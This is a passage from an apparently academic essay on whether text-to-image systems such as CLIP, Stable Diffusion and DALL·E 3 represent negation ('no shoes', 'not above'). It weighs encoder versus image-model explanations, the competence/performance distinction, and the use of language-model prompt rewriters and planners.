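The best evidence for this explanation is that CLIP did much better on multiple-choice questions after it was retrained on captions with negations. However, when given "no X", the retrained model chose the picture without the object barely more often than before.

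To settle whether models can learn a general meaning of "not", researchers could train the text encoder and the image model on accurate captions about absences for only half of the objects. If the generator then also leaves out the other half when asked, it has learned a general meaning. If it leaves out only the objects it saw negated, it has just added those to the objects it can omit, and the training data would have to cover every object separately.

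### The encoder marks "not" but the image model doesn't use it

Elfatairy and colleagues point out that an encoder that separates "not red" from "red" doesn't help if the image model can't use the distinction. They think improvement will probably require training on examples that contain negation, not just a new encoder or a negative prompt field.

One argument that the models represent "not" is that a simple classifier can detect negation in CLIP's vectors almost perfectly, and researchers can use the direction it finds to steer CLIP's searches. When Elfatairy and colleagues put the retrained encoder NegationCLIP into Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy hardly changed, although the runs with the old and new encoders used different guidance settings.

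But NegationCLIP may not represent this kind of negation very well. Elfatairy and colleagues also used it to score how well pictures matched their prompts, and compared its ranking with people's. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, multiplied here by 100, so that 100 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. NegationCLIP reached 29.4 on pictures for a single positive statement and 2.9 on pictures for a single negated one. Ordinary CLIP fell from 38.5 to −1.3. Each figure is based on 90 pictures, so the uncertainty is large, and the version used for scoring may differ from the one inside the generator. Still, if the retrained encoder barely distinguishes a correct "non-red" picture from a wrong one, its failure to help doesn't show that the image model failed to use a good signal.

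NegationCLIP's success with objects is evidence against this explanation. Stable Diffusion 1.4 left out unwanted objects much more often with the new encoder, even though nobody had retrained its image model. The image model could act on the difference between prompts with and without "not" when their vectors differed enough.

A researcher could test whether the text encoder or the image model is responsible by gradually strengthening the negation signal inside a generator, as Sammani and colleagues did for image search, and generating an image at each strength. If the negated object disappears at some strength, the encoder's signal was too weak. If it remains even at strengths that distort the image, the image model hasn't learned what the signal means. Training only the image model on negated captions would then show whether it can learn this.

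### Competence and performance

All four explanations leave open what to conclude when a generator is sometimes right. Conwell and colleagues discuss this using the distinction between competence and performance, which Firestone also applied to machines. They use "competence" to mean what a system could do in the right context.

Leivada and colleagues think it is a mistake to dismiss the distinction as outdated. Conwell and colleagues also want to keep it, but argue that it begins to blur for systems like DALL·E 3, which learn everything in one large network. They found that DALL·E 3 tended to do better on relations whose wording is more common in books. Only 2 of their 35 prompts appeared in Google's book data, so they averaged the frequencies of each prompt's two halves, such as "a potato under" and "under a spoon". The correlation between this average and people's judgments was 0.43 (95%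 confidence interval 0.11 to 0.63), which is suggestive but imprecise.

Suppose DALL·E 3 is asked for a potato under a spoon and usually draws the spoon under the potato, but gets it right in two pictures out of ten. If we call it competent and blame its habits for the failures, almost any occasional success would count as competence. When people make mistakes, we can often point to a cause separate from their knowledge, such as poor memory or clumsy hands. In a generator, the same weights hold whatever it has learned about "no" and its habit of drawing shoes on boys, so it is hard to separate the knowledge from the interference.

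The "right context" is also hard to define. A generator that fails on "no shoes" may succeed on "barefoot", but only because the rewording removes the negation. Conwell and colleagues similarly argue that a model that needs examples of every number up to some limit has a very large lookup table and little competence.

They propose stating in advance which competences we expect and including robustness across contexts in the definition. This is sensible for testing, but it loses part of what made the distinction useful, since babies count as knowing something about gravity even though they keep dropping things. Evans's test seems a better guide. Two correct pictures in ten would be good evidence of an operator if the generator did equally well on new objects and rare phrases, after allowing for how well it draws the positive versions and how often the object is missing anyway. They would be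 poor evidence if all the successes came from familiar cases such as bare feet and empty rooms.

### When another program handles the "not"

When a language model rewrites "a boy who has no shoes" as "a barefoot boy" for the image model, whether the system represents "not" depends on whether we count the language model as part of the system.

It would be unfair to require the image model to represent "not" alone. Conwell and colleagues suggest that people may also replace "not a sheep" with something positive before they picture it, and that the brain areas involved in visual imagery may be unable to process "not a potato" directly. If so, a person's visual imagination doesn't represent "not" either, even though the person does. By the same reasoning, a rewriter and an image model together could represent "not" if the combination works for new sentences.

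When GPT-4 rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3, it replaced the unwanted object in only about 13% of its rewrites. GPT-4 may have interpreted the sentence correctly each time, but the image model still received the name of the unwanted object, "potato".

The minus sign in negative prompting applies the same operation to any word the user enters, including unfamiliar ones, so it has some of the generality that an operator needs. But it acts on the content of a picture, not the truth of a statement. Subtracting "a cup above a plate" also pushes the picture away from cups and plates, even though "the cup is not above the plate" requires both. A person or another system therefore has to interpret the sentence first and decide what to subtract.

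Lian and colleagues' planning system does this with a language model, but what it can draw depends on what its plan can express. Conwell and colleagues tested a version of it that used GPT-4 on their 35 relation prompts. On average, 29.4% of people accepted its pictures, compared with about 45% for DALL·E 3. The gap was widest for "covering", at 14.3% compared with 54%. For a blanket covering a potato, the plan put a box for the potato inside a box for the blanket, and the image model tended to draw the potato on top. A correct plan would have left out the potato's box, because the potato should be hidden.

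GPT-4 may have represented the meaning of "covering" correctly, but the plan it wrote could not express that an object was present but hidden. A rewriter has a similar problem with "the cup is not above the plate". It has to choose one arrangement, such as "the cup is beside the plate", and the image model receives no indication that others were allowed. This does no harm for a single picture, which can show only one arrangement anyway.
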